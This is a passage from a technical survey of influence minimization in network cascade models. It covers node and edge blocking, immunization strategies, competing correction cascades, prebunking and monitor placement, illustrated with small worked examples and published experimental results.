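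CUCB and IMLinUCB both need edge-level feedback, meaning that the seeder sees which attempts succeeded. A company usually gets only node-level feedback, such as a list of who bought the product. Like the past logs used with EM, this list doesn't show whose attempt succeeded. *Online Influence Maximization under the Independent Cascade Model with Node-Level Feedback* (2021) shows that learning is still possible, but its worst-case regret bound is larger by a factor of √n/γ. (This γ is not the one in CUCB's bound.) If edge probabilities can be as high as 1/2 and some node has 20 incoming edges, 1/γ can be around a million.

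Optimism makes sense only if the seeder can correct mistakes in later campaigns. *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) considers a seeder who must choose using only a fixed log. It replaces each edge's estimate with a lower confidence bound, so an edge that succeeded in both of its two attempts ranks below one that succeeded in 200 of 400. CUCB would rank the first edge higher to learn more about it. The paper also extends the lower-bound method to node-level feedback.

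## Limiting a cascade by removing or hardening nodes and edges

A defender wants the opposite of what a seeder wants, and tries to keep a cascade small by removing at most k nodes or edges. Let σ_G(S) be the expected spread from the sources S in a network G, and let G − B be the same network without the blocker set B. The reduction is

D(B) = σ_G(S) − σ_{G−B}(S)

which is the expected number of activations that the blockers prevent. If the defender removes a node that would have become active, that node counts too.

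The best choice of B depends on what the defender knows and can do. An operator who has traced a computer worm to ten machines knows the sources, while a health service that vaccinates before the flu season does not. Removing a node can mean suspending an account or disconnecting a machine, and removing an edge can mean cancelling a flight route. Hardening a node, for example with a vaccine or a software patch, keeps it in the network but makes it harder to activate. The defender may act before the cascade starts or while it is spreading. Theory is most developed for removing nodes or edges before the cascade starts, when the sources are known.

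### One path or two

Under LT, blocking is about as tractable as seeding. Each node in an LT live-edge graph keeps at most one incoming edge, so tracing back from an active node gives a single live path to a source. Blocking saves the node exactly when it removes a node or edge on that path. In each live-edge graph, a blocker therefore saves a fixed set of nodes, those whose path runs through it, and a set of blockers saves the union of these sets. This makes D a coverage function, so it is monotone and submodular, and the greedy algorithm guarantees at least 63% of the best possible reduction, minus sampling error.

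*Optimizing the Structure of Diffusion Networks* (Khalil) establishes this property for edge changes under LT. *Influence Minimization via Blocking Strategies* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves it for blocking either nodes or edges. The argument assumes that the weight on a removed edge disappears instead of moving to the node's other incoming edges.

Under IC, a node may have two live paths from the source, in which case cutting only one doesn't stop it from activating. Chen and Wang (2026) give a five-node example in *Efficient Influence Minimization via Source-Integrated Sampling*. The source s has edges to a and b, each with probability 1/2. Nodes a and b each have an edge to t, and t has an edge to u, all with probability 1. Without blocking, a and b each activate with probability 1/2, and t and u each with probability 3/4, so the expected spread, including s, is 3.5.

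Blocking b alone prevents 1 activation on average: 1/2 from b itself, and 1/4 each from t and u, which can still activate through a. If the defender has already blocked a, b is the only remaining route to t and u, so blocking it prevents 1.5 activations on average. D is therefore not submodular, because the gain from blocking b rises after a is blocked. Under LT, with weights of 1/2 on the edges into t, blocking b prevents 1 activation on average whether or not a is blocked.

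With a budget of one, the best blocker is t, which prevents 1.5 activations on average. With a budget of two, the greedy algorithm blocks t and then either a or b, which prevents 2 in total, but blocking a and b together prevents 2.5.

That loss is small, but the greedy algorithm's loss can be much larger. Suppose a source has certain edges to a, b, c and d. Nodes a and b both have certain edges to the same 1,000 people, while c and d have one follower each. Removing a or b alone saves only that node, so with two blockers the greedy algorithm removes c and d and prevents 4 activations. Removing a and b would prevent 1,002.

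No known algorithm avoids this kind of mistake on every network. Xie and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for nodes and edges under both models. An earlier paper from the same group, *Minimizing the Influence of Misinformation via Vertex Blocking* (2023), shows that node blocking under IC is also APX-hard. This means that, unless P = NP, there is some fraction of the optimum below 100% that no fast algorithm can guarantee.

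A further obstacle is that a fast algorithm with a fixed approximation ratio for blocking under IC would also give one for the densest-k-subgraph problem, and no such algorithm is known. That problem asks for the k people in a friendship network with the most friendships among themselves. To turn it into a blocking problem, connect the source to every person by an edge with probability 1, and replace each friendship with a large group of nodes that both friends reach by edges with probability 1. Blocking k people saves a group only if both friends are blocked, so the best people to block are the k with the most friendships among themselves.

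### Testing every blocker at once

The obvious greedy method removes each candidate in turn, simulates the cascade again, and selects the candidate whose removal reduces the spread most. Xie and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind take more than three days on a Wikipedia voting network with about 7,000 nodes and 104,000 edges.

Xie and colleagues solve this with dominator trees, a tool from the analysis of computer programs. In a live-edge graph, node x dominates node y if every live path from the source to y passes through x. Removing only x saves exactly x and the nodes it dominates. Each node other than the source has one closest dominator, and linking each node to it gives a tree in which x's subtree consists of x and the nodes it dominates. A single pass through the tree therefore gives the reduction for every candidate. Their AdvancedGreedy algorithm averages these subtree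 sizes over many live-edge graphs, blocks the node with the largest average, and repeats.

In the five-node example, if both of the source's attempts succeed, t has two live paths and hangs directly below s in the tree, so the subtree of a contains only a. If only the attempt on a succeeds, the tree is the chain s, a, t, u, and the subtree of a has three nodes. Each case has probability 1/4, so the average for a is 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 3 = 1, as before. The same method works for edges if each edge is given an extra node in its middle. Under LT, the live edges reachable from the source already form the dominator tree.

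AdvancedGreedy is fast, but under IC it still picks blockers one at a time. GreedyReplace, from the same researchers, first picks blockers from among the source's neighbours, then tries to exchange each for a better node, in reverse order of selection. In the five-node example with two blockers, it starts with a and b, finds no improvement, and gets the full 2.5. With one blocker, it starts with a or b and exchanges it for t. *Efficient Influence Minimization via Node Blocking* points out that these exchanges take extra time. They also provide no guarantee. In the network with 1,000 shared followers, GreedyReplace starts with c and d, finds no single exchange that helps, and stops at 4.

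Xie and colleagues tested the methods on real networks with ten sources and a probability of 10%, 1% or 0.1% assigned to each edge at random. The table gives the spread remaining after blocking, including the sources.

| Network and blocked nodes | Random | Highest out-degree | AdvancedGreedy | GreedyReplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmailCore (1,005 nodes), 20 | 354.9 | 230.1 | 220.6 | 219.7 |
| EmailCore, 60 | 325.1 | 47.2 | 35.1 | 33.6 |
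| Wiki-Vote (7,115 nodes), 20 | 512.6 | 325.5 | 131.3 | 130.8 |
| EmailAll (265,214 nodes), 20 | 549.0 | 286.1 | 14.6 | 13.6 |

Blocking can be much more effective when the sources are known. On EmailAll, blocking the 20 nodes with the most outgoing edges left 286 nodes active, while the greedy choice left fewer than 15, including the ten sources. GreedyReplace did only slightly better than the greedy choice.

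On small extracts with about 100 nodes or edges, GreedyReplace came within 0.5% of the optimal spread, but the gap looks smaller than it is because the spread includes the ten sources. With four blocked edges, the optimal plan left 10.36 nodes active and GreedyReplace left 10.41, which is about 13% more activations when the sources are excluded.

Choosing edges by degree works much worse than choosing nodes by degree. In *Minimizing the Spread of Contamination by Blocking Links in a Network*, Kimura, Saito and Motoda (2008) found that a greedy method clearly outperformed conventional ways of removing links, and that blocking links between nodes with many outgoing links was not necessarily effective. Similarly, Xie and colleagues found that blocking 100 edges into nodes with high out-degree on EmailCore left about 364 nodes active, the same as blocking 100 edges at random, while GreedyReplace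 left 190. A well-connected node usually has many other incoming edges, so cutting one rarely isolates it.

A stricter aim is to cut people off from the infection completely. *Optimal link removal for epidemic mitigation* selects links to remove so that as many nodes as possible are no longer at risk. Only making a link less useful to the cascade does not count toward this objective.

### Bounds that the greedy algorithm can handle

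Because D isn't submodular under IC, some node-blocking algorithms use the sandwich method. *Rumor Blocking through Online Link Deletion on Social Networks*, by Yan, Li and colleagues, uses it to block edges.

A natural lower function counts a node as saved only if at least one of the blockers would have saved it on its own. For a and b in the five-node example, this gives 2 prevented activations instead of the true 2.5, because it misses the case in which both paths to t are live and the defender has to cut both. An upper function picks one live path to each active node and counts the node as saved if a blocker lies on that path, even if another live path remains. If it picks the path through a whenever both are live, it gives 1.5 prevented activations for a alone, when the true number is 1.

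The SIS epidemic model, in which people can be reinfected after they recover, allows a different kind of upper bound. *Minimizing cumulative infections in SIS epidemic models over networks via an edge* (2026) bounds the number of infections by ignoring the fact that someone who is currently infected can't be infected again until they recover. The bound adds up every route the infection could take as if the routes were separate, and deleting a set of edges removes every route that uses at least one of them. The reduction in the bound is therefore a coverage function, so greedy deletion has its usual guarantee. However, the guarantee applies to the bound, not to actual infections, and the bound requires an epidemic that would die out even without deleting edges.

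*Edge Deletion Algorithms for Minimizing Spread in SIR Epidemic Models* (2020) uses a similar bound for infections that leave people immune. It also shows that on certain random networks, the expected number of infections is itself very close to a function the greedy algorithm can handle.

### What 100 blocked accounts achieve

Chen and Wang's algorithm, SIG (Source-Integrated Greedy), uses the lower function but needs fewer samples because it computes the combined effect of all the sets of neighbours the source could activate in the first step. Other methods draw some of these sets at random, and a source with 1,000 neighbours has 2^1000 of them.

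1. Pick a target node t at random, draw live edges among the nodes that are not sources, and find every node that can reach t.
2. Build a dominator tree backwards from t. The ancestors of a node in this tree are the nodes that every live path from it to t must pass through.
3. For each node v in the tree, compute the probability that v is the lowest common ancestor of the neighbours that the sources activate. When it is, the nodes that could each save t alone are v and its ancestors.
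4. Repeat for many targets, then choose blockers greedily by the total probability they cover.
5. Draw fresh samples to estimate the true reduction, including savings that need several blockers together, and to compute an upper limit on the best possible reduction. Stop if the estimate is high enough compared with the limit. Otherwise, double the sample and start again.

In the five-node example with u as the target, the tree runs from u to t, and from t to both a and b. The sources activate only a, only b, or both, with probability 1/4 each. When both are active, their lowest common ancestor is t, so blocking t saves u in all three cases, while blocking a saves it only when a alone is active. A sampling method would have to draw these outcomes repeatedly to find the same numbers.

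Chen and Wang tested SIG on a network of 1.13 million YouTube users. They drew ten sources at random from the 200 users with the most outgoing edges, and gave each edge a probability of one divided by the number of edges into its target. Blocking 100 users lowered the estimated spread from about 80,900 users to 45,100, not counting the sources. Selecting which users to block took 2.3 seconds. The only other method that finished within 30 minutes took 22 minutes and prevented 2.6% fewer activations.

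Blocking fewer than 0.01% of users reduced the cascade by 44%, which is impressive, but more than half of the cascade remains. The first blockers also have the largest effect. Twenty blockers prevented about 18,900 activations, or 944 each, while going from 20 to 100 prevented 211 more per added blocker.

SIG certified that its blockers achieve at least 60% of the best possible reduction, with a very small chance of error. The best 100 blockers could therefore prevent at most about 59,700 activations, which would leave 21,200. On YouTube with 20 blockers, raising the certificate to 80% increased the running time from about 2 to 42 seconds but barely changed the reduction, so the blockers were probably already much better than the lower certificate required. SIG doesn't always find the best plan. On Flixster, with 100 blockers and probabilities learned from user activity, SIG prevented 537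 activations and AdvancedGreedy prevented 553.

The cascades are simulated and start from known sources, and the YouTube probabilities come from a rule that predicted real spread poorly in Goyal and colleagues' tests. The result is good evidence that SIG solves the problem quickly, but weak evidence about what suspending 100 real accounts would do.

A defender with a large enough budget can stop a cascade simply by removing every node the sources can directly activate. On a file-sharing network with 6,301 nodes, there were only 96 such nodes, so SIG, with a budget of 100 blockers, removed them all and stopped the cascade.

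### Immunizing without knowing the source

If the source is unknown, the defender can average D(B) over every possible starting point. Under LT this average is still submodular. But computing it requires a map of the network and a probability for every edge. A health service usually has neither, but immunization strategies need less data.

Suppose 1% of a large population have 100 contacts each and everyone else has four. Links are otherwise random, and an infection crosses each link with probability 10%. Following a random link leads to one of the well-connected people about 20% of the time. Someone who catches the infection with d contacts can pass it on to d − 1 others, so each new case causes on average

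0.1 · E[d(d − 1)] / E[d] = 0.1 · 110.9 / 4.96 ≈ 2.2

further cases, where E is the average over the population. Large outbreaks become impossible once this number falls below 1.

| Whom to immunize | Share of the population needed |
|---|---|
| People chosen at random | 55% |
| A random contact of each randomly chosen person | about 4.4% |
| The best-connected people first | 0.6% |

Random immunization is so inefficient because 99% of the doses go to people with few contacts. Immunizing by degree is far better but requires knowing who the hubs are. Reuven Cohen, Shlomo Havlin and Daniel ben-Avraham proposed the strategy in the middle row in 2003. Health workers pick people at random, ask each to name one contact at random, and immunize that contact. Like seeding the neighbours of randomly chosen people, this finds hubs without a full survey. The advantage disappears if everyone has the same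 number of contacts.

These numbers hold only if immunization always works, but vaccines and patches often provide only partial protection. In the five-node example, suppose the defender hardens t with a measure that is 50% effective. If the measure is all-or-nothing, protecting t fully half of the time and not at all otherwise, it prevents 0.75 activations, half as many as removing t would. If it instead halves the probability that each attempt on t succeeds, it prevents only 0.625, because t faces two attempts when both a and b are active. All-or-nothing hardening is equivalent to blocking a random subset of the chosen set, so the greedy guarantee still holds under LT.

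Degree can also mislead a defender who does have a map. For example, an infection that people recover from can keep circulating in a group of 12 people who all know each other long after it would have died out around a hub with 100 contacts who don't know one another. One measure of how well a network sustains an infection is the largest eigenvalue λ of its adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. Roughly, λ is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each step. An infection tends to die out if its infection rate divided by its recovery rate is below 1/λ.

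The hub and its contacts have λ = 10, and the group of 12 has λ = 11, so the whole network has λ = 11. Removing the hub leaves λ at 11, but removing one member of the group, who has only 11 contacts, lowers it to 10. This raises the threshold from 1/11 to 1/10, so an infection with a ratio of 0.095 goes from above the threshold to below it.

Hanghang Tong and several co-authors introduced NetShield in 2010 to find such nodes. It computes the eigenvector u that belongs to λ, which gives each node i a value u_i, and scores a blocker set B by

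2λ · Σ_{i in B} u_i² − Σ_{i, j in B} A_ij · u_i · u_j

where A_ij is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The first term favours nodes that lie on many routes. The second corrects for links between two blockers, which the first term counts twice. The score is monotone and submodular, so the greedy algorithm gets at least 63% of its maximum, but it only approximates the drop in λ. For one member of the group of 12, the score is 2 · 11/12 ≈ 1.83, while λ actually falls by 1. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Eigen-Optimization on Large Graphs by Edge Manipulation*, extend the approach to deleting and adding edges.

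Lowering λ is a reasonable aim when an infection could start anywhere and people can catch it repeatedly, but it differs from maximizing D(B). If the infection starts at the hub, it can still reach many of the 100 contacts directly, and removing a member of the other group does not protect them.

### Blocking while the cascade is spreading

A defender who waits can see where the cascade is going before choosing which node to block. Suppose a source has edges to a and b, each with probability 1/2. Node a has a certain edge to c, which has certain edges to ten followers, and b leads in the same way to d and ten other followers. If the defender must place a single blocker in advance, the best choice is a or b, which prevents 6 activations on average. A defender who waits one step can block c if a is active, or d if only b is. This prevents 11 activations with probability 3/4, or 8.25 on average.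 After two steps, c or d is already active if the cascade got past the source, so the blocker can save only one follower, or 0.75 on average.

The firefighter problem, which Bert Hartnell posed in 1995, is the standard model of such a race. A fire starts at one node. In each turn, the defender permanently protects one node that is not burning, and then the fire spreads to every unprotected neighbour of a burning node. The aim is to save as many nodes as possible. The spread is deterministic, so all of the difficulty comes from timing.

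Protecting the node that saves the most nodes each turn can save fewer overall. Suppose the fire starts at a node with neighbours x and y, and the defender can protect one node per turn. Node x leads to a single node z with eight leaves, so x's branch has ten nodes. Node y has eight leaves, so its branch has nine. The greedy defender protects x, and in the next turn can save only one of y's leaves, for a total of 11 nodes. Protecting y first and then z saves 18, because protecting z still saves nine of the ten nodes in x's branch after x burns.

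Even on trees where no node has more than three neighbours, finding the best plan is NP-hard. But a tree has only one path from the fire to each node, so the number of saved nodes is a coverage function, as under LT. On any tree, the greedy strategy therefore saves at least half as many nodes as the best plan, and later algorithms get within any chosen percentage of the best. On general networks, Elliot Anshelevich and co-authors proved in 2009 that approximating the maximum number of saved nodes within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any ε > 0.

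The number of nodes a defender can protect per turn may matter more than choosing them perfectly. On an infinite square grid, a defender can contain a fire by protecting two nodes per turn, but not by protecting only one, however well it is chosen. If protection also spreads from neighbour to neighbour, the problem becomes more like a contest between two cascades.

### What blocking costs

D(B) counts a blocked node as a success, although a disconnected machine may be as useless as an infected one. If every blocked node counts as a loss, the net benefit is D(B) − |B|, where |B| is the number of blockers. In the five-node example, the net benefit of blocking t is then 0.5 instead of 1.5. Blocking a and b also gives 0.5, so the second blocker adds no net benefit.

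Blocking an edge usually does less damage than removing a whole node, but the damage can still be large. If only five links connect two offices of 100 people each, cutting all five protects one office from a cascade that starts in the other and leaves the links within each office intact. It also disconnects 10,000 pairs of people who could previously reach each other.

*Influence Minimization Under Budget and Matroid Constraints* (2019) aims to limit harmful actors while disrupting the network's structure as little as possible. It measures spread with a credit model like that of Goyal and colleagues, which makes the benefit of deleting edges submodular. Matroid constraints restrict which edges the defender may delete together, for instance by allowing at most two deletions per person, so that nobody loses most of their contacts. Under such a constraint, the plain greedy algorithm guarantees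 at least half of the best possible reduction in spread.

Blocking a cascade may also burden some people and benefit others. Zahoor, Bashir and Gillani (2026) object in *From Propagation to Protection* that influence minimization usually gives no priority to the most vulnerable people. Weighting each node by the harm its activation would cause partly answers this objection, and D remains submodular under LT.

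Permanent blocks also reduce the reach of everything else the network carries. Suppose blocking 100 accounts prevents 35,800 activations in a harmful cascade that happens once a year, but also means that each ordinary message reaches ten fewer people. At ten messages a day, the network loses 36,500 useful deliveries a year, slightly more than the harmful activations prevented. If the defender can detect the cascade in time and lift the blocks after a week, the loss falls to about 700.

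## Limiting a cascade by spreading a rival one

A defender can recruit some nodes to spread a competing message instead of removing them. A health agency facing a false rumour might ask a few well-connected people to pass on a correction. Anyone who accepts the correction first doesn't adopt the rumour, and may correct others too. The network stays intact, but IC and LT need extra rules for what happens when the two cascades meet.

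I call the harmful cascade the rumour and the defender's cascade the correction, although the same models apply to rival products. The correction starts at nodes called counter-seeds.

### When two messages meet

In the two-cascade version of IC, each edge has one probability for the rumour and another for the correction. A node that has just adopted either message gets one chance to pass it to each neighbour that has neither. In competitive LT, each node has a separate set of weights and a separate random threshold for each message, and adopts the message that reaches its threshold first. In most versions, nodes never switch messages.

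If both messages reach a person in the same step, the model needs a tie rule, and the choice of rule can change which counter-seed is best. For example, suppose five people, s₁, a, c, b and s₂, are in a row, and each passes either message to their neighbours with probability 1. The rumour starts at both ends, and the defender has one counter-seed.

| Counter-seed | Nodes saved if the correction wins ties | Nodes saved if the rumour wins ties |
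|---|---|---|
| c | 3 | 1 |
| a or b | 2 | 2 |

If the correction starts at c, it reaches a and b in the same step as the rumour, so the outcome depends on the tie rule. If it starts at a, it reaches c one step before the rumour, so no tie occurs. If a coin toss settles each tie, all three choices save two nodes on average.

The relative speed of the two cascades matters in the same way. If the correction takes two steps to cross an edge and the rumour takes one, a counter-seed at c saves only c under any tie rule.

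The ban on switching is convenient, but it means a correction has no effect on anyone who has already adopted the rumour. *Efficient and timely misinformation blocking under varying cost constraints* (2017) uses a variant of LT in which people can alternate between competing beliefs, and still obtains a 63% approximation guarantee.

### A counter-seed compared with a removed node

In the five-node network used for blocking, the source s activates a and b with probability 1/2 each. Either of them is certain to activate t, which is certain to activate u. Removing a prevents 1 activation on average, and removing t prevents 1.5.

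Suppose the defender instead uses node a as a counter-seed, and the correction crosses each edge with probability p. Node a can no longer pass on the rumour, which prevents 1 activation as before. With probability p, node a also corrects t one step before the rumour could arrive from b. Since b has the rumour half of the time, the correction then saves both t and u half of the time. The expected number of activations prevented is therefore 1 + p.

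A counter-seed at t prevents 1.5 activations for any p, so placing it at a is better when p is above 1/2. At p = 0 the correction never spreads, so a counter-seed has the same effect as removal.

The advantage also depends on starting early. At p = 1, the best counter-seed prevents 2 activations if the correction starts with the rumour. If the correction starts one step after the rumour, the best choice is t, which prevents 1.5. With a two-step delay, only seeding u helps, preventing 0.75. With a three-step delay, the correction can't prevent any activations.

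### When the greedy guarantee holds

Influence blocking maximization is the problem of choosing k counter-seeds, given the rumour's sources, to maximize the expected number of nodes saved. A node is saved if it would have adopted the rumour without the correction but doesn't with it.

The problem is NP-hard in the versions discussed here. For a related competitive model, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show in *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation while Effectively Raising Awareness in Social Networks* that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best result, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

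Whether the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reach 63% of the optimum depends on how likely the correction is to cross each edge. In *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2011) study IC with a single source of misinformation and a correction that wins ties but may start late. They show that the number of saved nodes is submodular if the correction is certain to cross every edge, or if both messages have the same probability of crossing each edge.

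If both messages spread along each edge with the same probability, one live-edge graph can represent both. A node is saved exactly when its distance from some counter-seed, plus the delay, is no greater than its distance from the source. Each counter-seed therefore saves a fixed set of nodes in that graph, and several counter-seeds save the union of their sets. This makes the number of nodes saved a coverage function, like the number that ordinary seeds activate in a live-edge graph.

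The same reasoning applies to any correction that is at least as likely as the rumour to cross each edge. Only one message uses a given edge, so a single random number can decide both whether the edge would carry the rumour and whether it would carry the correction. Every edge that would carry the rumour would then also carry the correction, and if a group of counter-seeds saves a node, one of them would have saved it alone.

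Submodularity can fail when the correction is less contagious than the rumour. Suppose the rumour is certain to reach a and b, and either one would pass it to t. A counter-seed at x can correct a, and one at y can correct b, but the correction never travels on to t. Seeding x alone saves only a, and seeding y alone saves only b, but seeding both saves a, b and t. Budak and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the general problem isn't submodular. The same two-path problem affects node removal under IC. Here it arises when a dull correction competes with an exciting rumour, which is the case a defender should expect.

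*Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model* (He, Song and colleagues, 2011) claims that, under LT, the number of saved nodes is submodular even when the two messages have unrelated weights. The proof compares the lengths of the two messages' paths without checking whether the rumour has already taken a node on the correction's path.

This omission matters in a network where every weight is 1 and the rumour wins ties, as in their model. The rumour reaches a node g in two steps, through h, and reaches 100 followers in four steps by a separate route. A correction starting at x reaches g in two steps, through one other node, and would reach the followers one step later. Node h can pass on the rumour but not the correction.

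- A counter-seed at x saves nobody, because the rumour wins the tie at g.
- A counter-seed at h saves h and g.
- Counter-seeds at x and h save h, g and all 100 followers, because the correction now gets through g.

The gain from x rises from 0 to 100 after h is chosen, which contradicts the theorem. The greedy algorithm may still do well under this model, but the 63% guarantee doesn't follow.

The guarantee does hold under a simpler rule, in which each node keeps one incoming edge for both messages and adopts whichever message arrives over it. A counter-seed placed at the start then saves exactly the nodes that removing the seeded node would save, so the result for blocking under LT also applies here.

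### The cost of a late start

Budak and colleagues simulated counter-campaigns on four regional Facebook networks with 6,117 to 26,455 users. They measured a counter-campaign's delay as a share of the time the rumour's cascade would have lasted. On the 2008 Santa Barbara network, which had 12,814 users, a single counter-seed with a 20% delay saved 90–95% of the people the rumour would otherwise have reached.

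That result assumes that the correction crosses every edge with certainty, so one person can spread it through a well-connected network. When both messages had the same probabilities, ten counter-seeds saved about 72% at the same delay.

Every method saved far fewer people when the correction started later. When the correction was certain to spread, the number saved dropped quickly as the delay rose to 35% and 50%. At 70%, all methods did poorly, and choosing the users with the most links saved almost nobody, since the rumour tends to reach such users early. The greedy algorithm did better than simpler methods at long delays, but the difference hardly mattered because so few people were left to save.

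One simple method nearly matched the greedy algorithm in most tests. It picks people whom the rumour hasn't yet had time to reach and who are expected to infect the most others if it does. A defender is therefore likely to gain more from starting a day earlier than from choosing better counter-seeds.

Time spent choosing where to start the rival cascade delays its release. Xinran He and colleagues report that the greedy algorithm took more than eight hours on a network of 6,400 nodes. Their faster method, CLDAG, considers only a small acyclic network around each node, where it can calculate the chance that each message arrives at each step. The steps matter because a node adopts the message that reaches it first. In simulations on a mobile-phone network and two co-authorship networks, with 15,200 to 37,100 nodes, CLDAG limited the spread as well as the greedy algorithm where the researchers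 could run both, and was about 100 times faster.

Sometimes only the activations before a deadline, such as an election, matter. *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counts only the nodes that the rumour would reach within τ steps. Both messages start together and have the same edge probabilities, so the distance argument still applies, and the number of saved nodes is submodular whichever message wins ties.

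The BIS algorithm adapts reverse sampling. It searches backwards from a random node over live edges, one step at a time, until it reaches a source of the rumour. Starting the correction at any node found in an earlier step could have protected the random node. Nodes found in the same step as the source count only if the correction wins ties. BIS also simulates the rumour forwards to estimate each node's risk, and gives more weight to nodes at higher risk.

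Shi and colleagues tested BIS on four networks with 1,461 to 400,727 nodes, using 100 rumour sources, a limit of three steps, and 10 to 100 counter-seeds. BIS performed nearly as well as the greedy algorithm wherever greedy could finish, and ran up to 1,000 times faster. It beat the other methods in nearly every test, except on a network of 8,623 nodes, where two evolutionary search methods did about 2% better under two of the three tie rules.

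### Two sellers in one market

A company usually cares about its own sales rather than how many customers its rival loses. Shishir Bharathi, David Kempe and Mahyar Salek studied this version of the problem in 2007, using IC with the same edge probabilities for every company. They added random delays to the edges so that two companies never reach a customer at the same time.

The last company to choose its seeds has an easier problem because it can see where its rivals have started. In a live-edge graph with delays, it wins a customer exactly when one of its seeds reaches that customer before any rival seed does. Each of its seeds wins a fixed set of customers, so its total is again a coverage function, and the greedy algorithm wins at least 63% as many customers as the best possible choice of seeds. Even the best choice may win few customers if a rival has already taken the only important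 hub.

Choosing first is harder because the company has to anticipate that reply. Bharathi and his co-authors found a way to get within any chosen percentage of the best first choice, but only on trees. According to Budak and colleagues, later experiments by Tim Carnes and others suggested that the first company should choose nodes with many links, and Jan Kostka and others showed that moving first isn't always an advantage.

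The last company's guarantee can also fail when the products spread differently. In 2010, Allan Borodin, Yuval Filmus and Joel Oren extended LT to competing products in several ways. Xinran He and colleagues report that one of these models is essentially their own with a random tie rule, and that a company's own spread isn't submodular in that model.

The network with 100 followers illustrates the problem if we treat the correction as a company's product. Seeding x alone wins two customers, x and the node after it. If h is already a seed, adding x wins 103 more customers, because the product can now pass through g to the followers. Taking a customer from a rival can therefore be worth far more than that customer's own purchase.

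### Preparing people before the rumour arrives

Prebunking means warning people about false claims, or teaching them common manipulation techniques, before they encounter a rumour. *Network Prebunking Problem* (Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) studies whom to prebunk when the budget covers only k people.

In this model, a person v who hears the rumour first believes it with probability q_v and otherwise starts spreading a correction. Anyone who hears the correction first, or hears both messages at the same time, accepts the correction. The two messages are equally likely to cross an edge. Prebunking v lowers q_v to (1 − ε_v) · q_v, where ε_v is how strongly prebunking affects v.

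In the five-node network, suppose everyone believes the rumour unless prebunked, and prebunking always works. Prebunking node a prevents 1.5 activations, while removing it prevents 1 and placing an immediate counter-seed there prevents 2. A prebunked person starts spreading the correction only when the rumour reaches them, so prebunking node a does not protect node t when the rumour reaches only node b.

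The number of people who end up with the correction is monotone and submodular in the set of prebunked people, so the greedy guarantee applies. Once a person rejects the rumour, their correction protects everyone who has a shortest live path from the source that runs through that person.

Node blocking is a special case of the broader model, in which the correction can have its own edge probabilities. In node blocking, everyone believes the rumour unless prebunked, prebunking always works, and the correction never crosses an edge, so a prebunked person passes on nothing. The proof of submodularity doesn't cover this case because it assumes that both messages spread equally well. This is consistent with the fact that submodularity fails for node blocking under IC.

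Furutani and colleagues tested their method on two networks built from news shared on Twitter, with 30,813 and 75,915 nodes, and prebunked up to 200 people. They estimated each person's susceptibility from the fraction of the news they had shared that was fake, and assumed that prebunking halved it on average. Their method favoured people who were likely both to hear the rumour and to believe it. It consistently reduced the simulated rumour's spread more than the alternatives did, including ranking people by degree or by susceptibility alone. Prebunking people at random had almost no effect.

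They also compared prebunking with blocking and correction on the same networks. Blocking reduced the rumour's spread most, and an immediate correction did about as well. Delaying the correction by just one step made it much less effective. Prebunking was less effective than blocking or an immediate correction, because it usually only lowers the chance that someone shares the rumour.

These networks probably exaggerate the harm from delay. They combine all news articles into a single source and have barely more edges than nodes, so they are close to trees. A one-step delay rules out all of the source's direct neighbours as counter-seeds, and there are few other routes for a correction to catch up.

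These tests also don't account for two problems with real corrections. Furutani and colleagues cite evidence that misinformation can keep affecting people's reasoning after a retraction, and that corrections mostly reach people who already doubted the claim. If the edges towards likely believers rarely carry the correction, a counter-seed does little more than blocking an account would.

Blocking needs no persuasive message, but it silences people and may provoke complaints about censorship. Prebunking avoids these problems and doesn't depend on noticing the rumour in time, though its effect can fade if the rumour arrives months later. A correction is most attractive when the defender can prepare it in advance, for example when the same false claims about polling places return at every election.

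## Placing monitors to detect a cascade early

A defender has to notice a cascade before correcting or blocking it. If the defender doesn't know where the next cascade will start, they can choose k nodes to watch, called monitors. They learn of the cascade when it first activates a monitor. In the basic version, monitoring is error-free and doesn't affect the spread.

### What counts as early

Let i be one possible cascade, with probability P(i), and let T(i, u) be the time when it activates node u, or infinity if it never does. A set M of monitors detects cascade i at time t, the smallest T(i, u) over the nodes u in M. The defender's penalty depends on t.

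| Objective | Penalty if detected at time t | Penalty if never detected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cascades detected | 0 | 1 |
| Time to detection | t, up to a fixed horizon | the horizon, such as 30 days |
| Nodes affected before detection | nodes active at time t | nodes active at the end |

Write π_i(t) for the penalty. The defender wants to maximize the expected reduction in penalty compared with having no monitors, which Leskovec (2017) calls the expected reward:

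R(M) = Σ_i P(i) · [π_i(∞) − π_i(T(i, M))]

All three versions of R are monotone and submodular for the same reason. In any one cascade, each monitor would achieve a fixed reduction on its own. None of the three penalties decreases over time, so the monitor that the cascade reaches first achieves the largest reduction, and the others add nothing. A set's reduction is therefore the largest of its members' individual reductions. A new monitor adds only the amount by which its own reduction exceeds the current largest, and that amount never increases as the set grows. Averaging over cascades preserves both properties, so the greedy algorithm guarantees at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

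The objectives can still favour different monitors. Suppose nine in ten cascades stop at five nodes and the rest reach 1,000. Monitor x detects every small cascade when two nodes are active but misses the large ones, while monitor y detects every large cascade when 100 nodes are active but misses the small ones. Then x detects 90% of cascades and y only 10%. But if cascades stop on detection, x prevents an average of 0.9 · 3 = 2.7 activations per cascade and y prevents 0.1 · 900 = 90.

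### A good seed can be a useless monitor

A seed should be able to reach many nodes, while a monitor should be reachable from many. Suppose a hub h has edges to 100 followers, each follower has an edge to a node c, and every edge has probability 1. Seeding h activates all 102 nodes. But h has no incoming edges, so as a monitor it notices only cascades that start at h itself. Node c activates nobody else, yet every cascade in the network reaches it. (It may be late. When the cascade starts at h, everyone is active by the time c notices.)

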